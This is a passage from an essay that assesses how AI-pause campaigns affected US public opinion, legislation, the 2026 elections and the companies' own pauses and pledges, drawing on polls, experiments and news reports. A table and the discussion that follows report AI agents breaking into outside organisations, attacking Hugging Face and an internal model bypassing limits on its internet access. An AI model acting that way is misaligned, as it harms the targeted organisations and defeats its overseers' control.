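| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, 2,000 US adults | Developing superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe, or never |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% say too fast |
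| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026, US adults | New data centres in the country | About two-thirds against |

The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both campaign on AI risk, so they have a stake in the results of their polls. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar majority in a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Eight in ten respondents to the same poll thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

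Public support depends heavily on the exact demand. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe with people who would never accept it. That result supports the institute's own conditional prohibition, but it doesn't show that most Americans want the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill.

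People also answer differently when a question concerns their own lives. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. By contrast, even more people opposed a data centre in their own community than opposed new ones in general.

Few respondents could judge a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so questions about data centres are probably the closest a general poll can get to asking about compute. They are a poor substitute, because someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about superintelligence give the same answer. The ABC News poll suggests that practical worries are more common than fear of superintelligence. A third of respondents saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of it hacking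 secure computers and 65% of it threatening many jobs.

None of this shows that campaigners changed anyone's mind. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The 2023 letter appeared in that period, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. In June 2025, after two more years of petitions and protests, the share was 50%.

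### What experiments and interviews add

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

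This is good evidence against the fear, held by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, that talk of future digital minds would distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose which danger to write a bill about. The experiments also measured people's views soon after they read a headline, and the effect might fade within days.

Another possibility is that radical campaigners make moderate ones look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 participants, using the animal rights and climate movements. A radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement because of its tactics, such as damaging property, and not because of its more extreme goals. If the result carries over to AI, the demand for a ban on superintelligence would not by itself make embedded evaluators or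 waiting periods more popular. The AI protests have mostly been peaceful marches, without the radical tactics that produced the effect in the study.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT approached the first hundred signatories of the 2023 letter and interviewed those who agreed to talk. Many had not believed a six-month pause would happen. Relatively few were mainly worried about a threat to humanity's survival, and a good number were more troubled by how fast companies were racing to release products. These signatories used the letter to raise an alarm. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people expected, or even wanted, exactly what the letter requested.

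### From open letters to bills

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that it had had more impact than he expected. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the British government's plan for an AI safety summit. He also thought the letter had made it socially acceptable to express fear about AI. Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own campaign, and ChatGPT was another obvious reason for politicians to hold hearings in 2023.

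The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a U.S. Senate bill, contains firmer evidence of the campaigns' effect. In its opening findings, Sanders quotes the central demand of the 2025 statement on superintelligence and a long passage of the 2023 letter, including its call for a six-month pause. He also cites Demis Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if he knew others had paused too, which is similar to Michaël Trazzi's conditional pledge.

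The bill quotes the campaigners, but it restricts construction, which neither text requested. Sanders may have already wanted the measure and looked for respectable quotations to support it. Six of the ten warnings in the bill's findings are about machines replacing workers. Only one of the ten, Geoffrey Hinton's, gives a probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office cited the summer's break-ins and the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of models it couldn't make safe, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development". The sponsors presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. The announcement doesn't mention the 2025 statement or any protest.

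None of the federal bills had become law by December 2026. The Senate version of the superintelligence bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). All the pending federal bills will lapse in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill when the new Congress meets (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original sponsors, wants her party to take it up on the first day.

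Even with Democratic majorities, a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then the signature of a president who opposes it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release a new model.

Campaigners have had more success in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, a weaker bill that doesn't restrict training, and Newsom signed it. Co-sponsors in California help to develop a bill and lobby for it, so Encode's part in the law is well documented.

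### Elections and money

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The 56% figure probably overstates how much the issue mattered, since voters can call several issues a major factor. It also doesn't show which candidates benefited.

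Democrats used the subject more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both appealed to unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. But Democrats gained across the country, in a year when voters had many other reasons to vote against the president's party, so an unpopular data centre may have helped Hinojosa without being the reason she won.

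Local referendums are better evidence because voters decide a single question. Bloomberg reported that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a tally of about 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. On either count, most restrictions succeeded. Landes attributes the votes mainly to the usual local complaints, so they are victories more for the neighbours' campaign than for people who fear frontier training.

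Two political networks with AI money fought over the rules for developers. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, has funding from Dario Amodei, Anthropic and other safety advocates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. The figures come from Bloomberg's report, which appears as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
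|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats and did badly in close contests. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. In South Carolina, two committees spent a combined $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

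The pro-regulation side has also lost an expensive race. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, but he lost his primary in June. Greg Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million that year, then withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after strong protests over the race from OpenAI employees. This is one of the few cases in which it is known who applied the pressure, what decision they wanted and how much money was at stake.

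Winning elections may matter less than blocking bills, for which Leading the Future needs only 41 senators.

Public First doesn't support a pause. The Future of Life Institute is the best-funded organiser of the demands for a pause and a ban. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated tokens then valued at about $665 million. That is more than both election networks spent together, but it is meant to pay for years of work.

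### Pledges and pauses at the companies

No AI company paused in response to the 2023 letter. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected any to. He said many executives had privately told him they wanted a pause, but none could stop alone.

Training compute offers a rough check on whether companies quietly slowed down, and it shows no sign of a six-month stop. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is growth of about 3.9-fold a year, compared with a trend of fivefold a year since 2020. A shortage of chips or power could explain the difference, as could comparing only two models.

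Promises have also been unreliable. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, which no longer promises a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over competitors. Three years of campaigning had not prevented the change, which Anthropic attributed to the same competitive pressure that the campaigners describe.

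Five months later, companies did begin to stop some of their training:

| Date | Company | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training, including two weeks of reinforcement learning for models near release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks, and outside hacking tests | Followed its models' break-ins at three organisations |
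| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An internal model bypassed limits on internet access |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

The timing supports the companies' explanation for the pauses between July and September. No pause followed the San Francisco march of 11 July until OpenAI found out what its agents had done. Sam Altman said the breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", had forced the company to pause training (Axios). The employees' letter came out after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so it can't have caused the first pause.

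Campaigners may still have influenced what the companies did next. After an incident, a company could have repaired its test environment without pausing training. By 2026, researchers and executives had been discussing pauses for three years, and some OpenAI staff were publicly calling for a slowdown. Their influence is plausible, but nobody has produced a memo or a witness to confirm that campaigners affected the companies' decisions.

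Anthropic's delay in November is the most likely example of campaigning having an effect, because Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He had signed the employees' letter in July and borrowed its word "pacing" for his essays. But in the essay that discussed the delay, he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If campaigners influenced him, they were probably those inside his own industry.

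The six-week delay is about a quarter of the six months that the 2023 letter requested. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a company that waits that long gives up a 20% increase in the size of its largest run (5<sup>6/52</sup> ≈ 1.2). Amodei considers this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, a speedup that a single six-week wait would not undo.

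Outsiders also cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had postponed a pretraining run for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also makes a practical motive more likely, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to guard its most valuable property.

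OpenAI's language is now closer to the campaigners', but the company has not adopted their demands. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to promise the same (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). They want the industry to agree on limits that rise as safeguards improve. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

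They said that the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind competitors. Trazzi's conditional pledge uses the same reasoning. But Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that nobody has yet turned the proposed limits into workable standards, so they don't restrain any training run today.

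### Whether the campaigns helped the companies

Critics of the letters have long argued that warning about an all-powerful product advertises it. Events in 2026 fit this claim quite well for warnings that come from the seller. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). On the day it announced its delay in November, its shares closed 15.9% higher. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the announcement may explain only part of the rise.

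The claim is less convincing for campaigners outside the industry. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months before the 2023 letter, so investors didn't need the letter to learn that language models were valuable. And if warnings sold products, the industry's backers would have little reason to spend $8 million on defeating Bores. Warnings may, however, both impress investors and frighten voters, which would raise share prices and also make regulation more likely.

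A related charge is that the campaigns serve established companies. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, two weeks before the date on a letter that asked his competitors to stop. He stood to gain from a pause, though as a newcomer trying to catch up, and he gained nothing because nobody paused. In the 2026 elections, Anthropic funded support for stricter rules, and the president of OpenAI paid for the campaign against them. The leading developers have different interests in regulation, and a law that suits Anthropic may hurt OpenAI. The charge is strongest against Public First, because a company that helps to elect legislators can expect some influence on the rules it will have to follow.

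The last accusation is that campaigners have turned AI into a partisan issue. In June 2025 Pew found almost no gap between the parties, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two polls can't measure the change exactly because their questions differ, but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole change.

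The moratorium and superintelligence bills probably contributed to the split between the parties, since their main sponsors are prominent figures on the left. Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Leading the Future's Republican arm probably contributed too. The Future of Life Institute had tried to prevent a split by recruiting Steve Bannon as well as Susan Rice. The parties still haven't split on some dangers. Majorities in both see a high risk that AI will hack secure computers. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida with more than $2 million in advertising from Leading the Future, came out in favour of the state regulations that the group's funders oppose.
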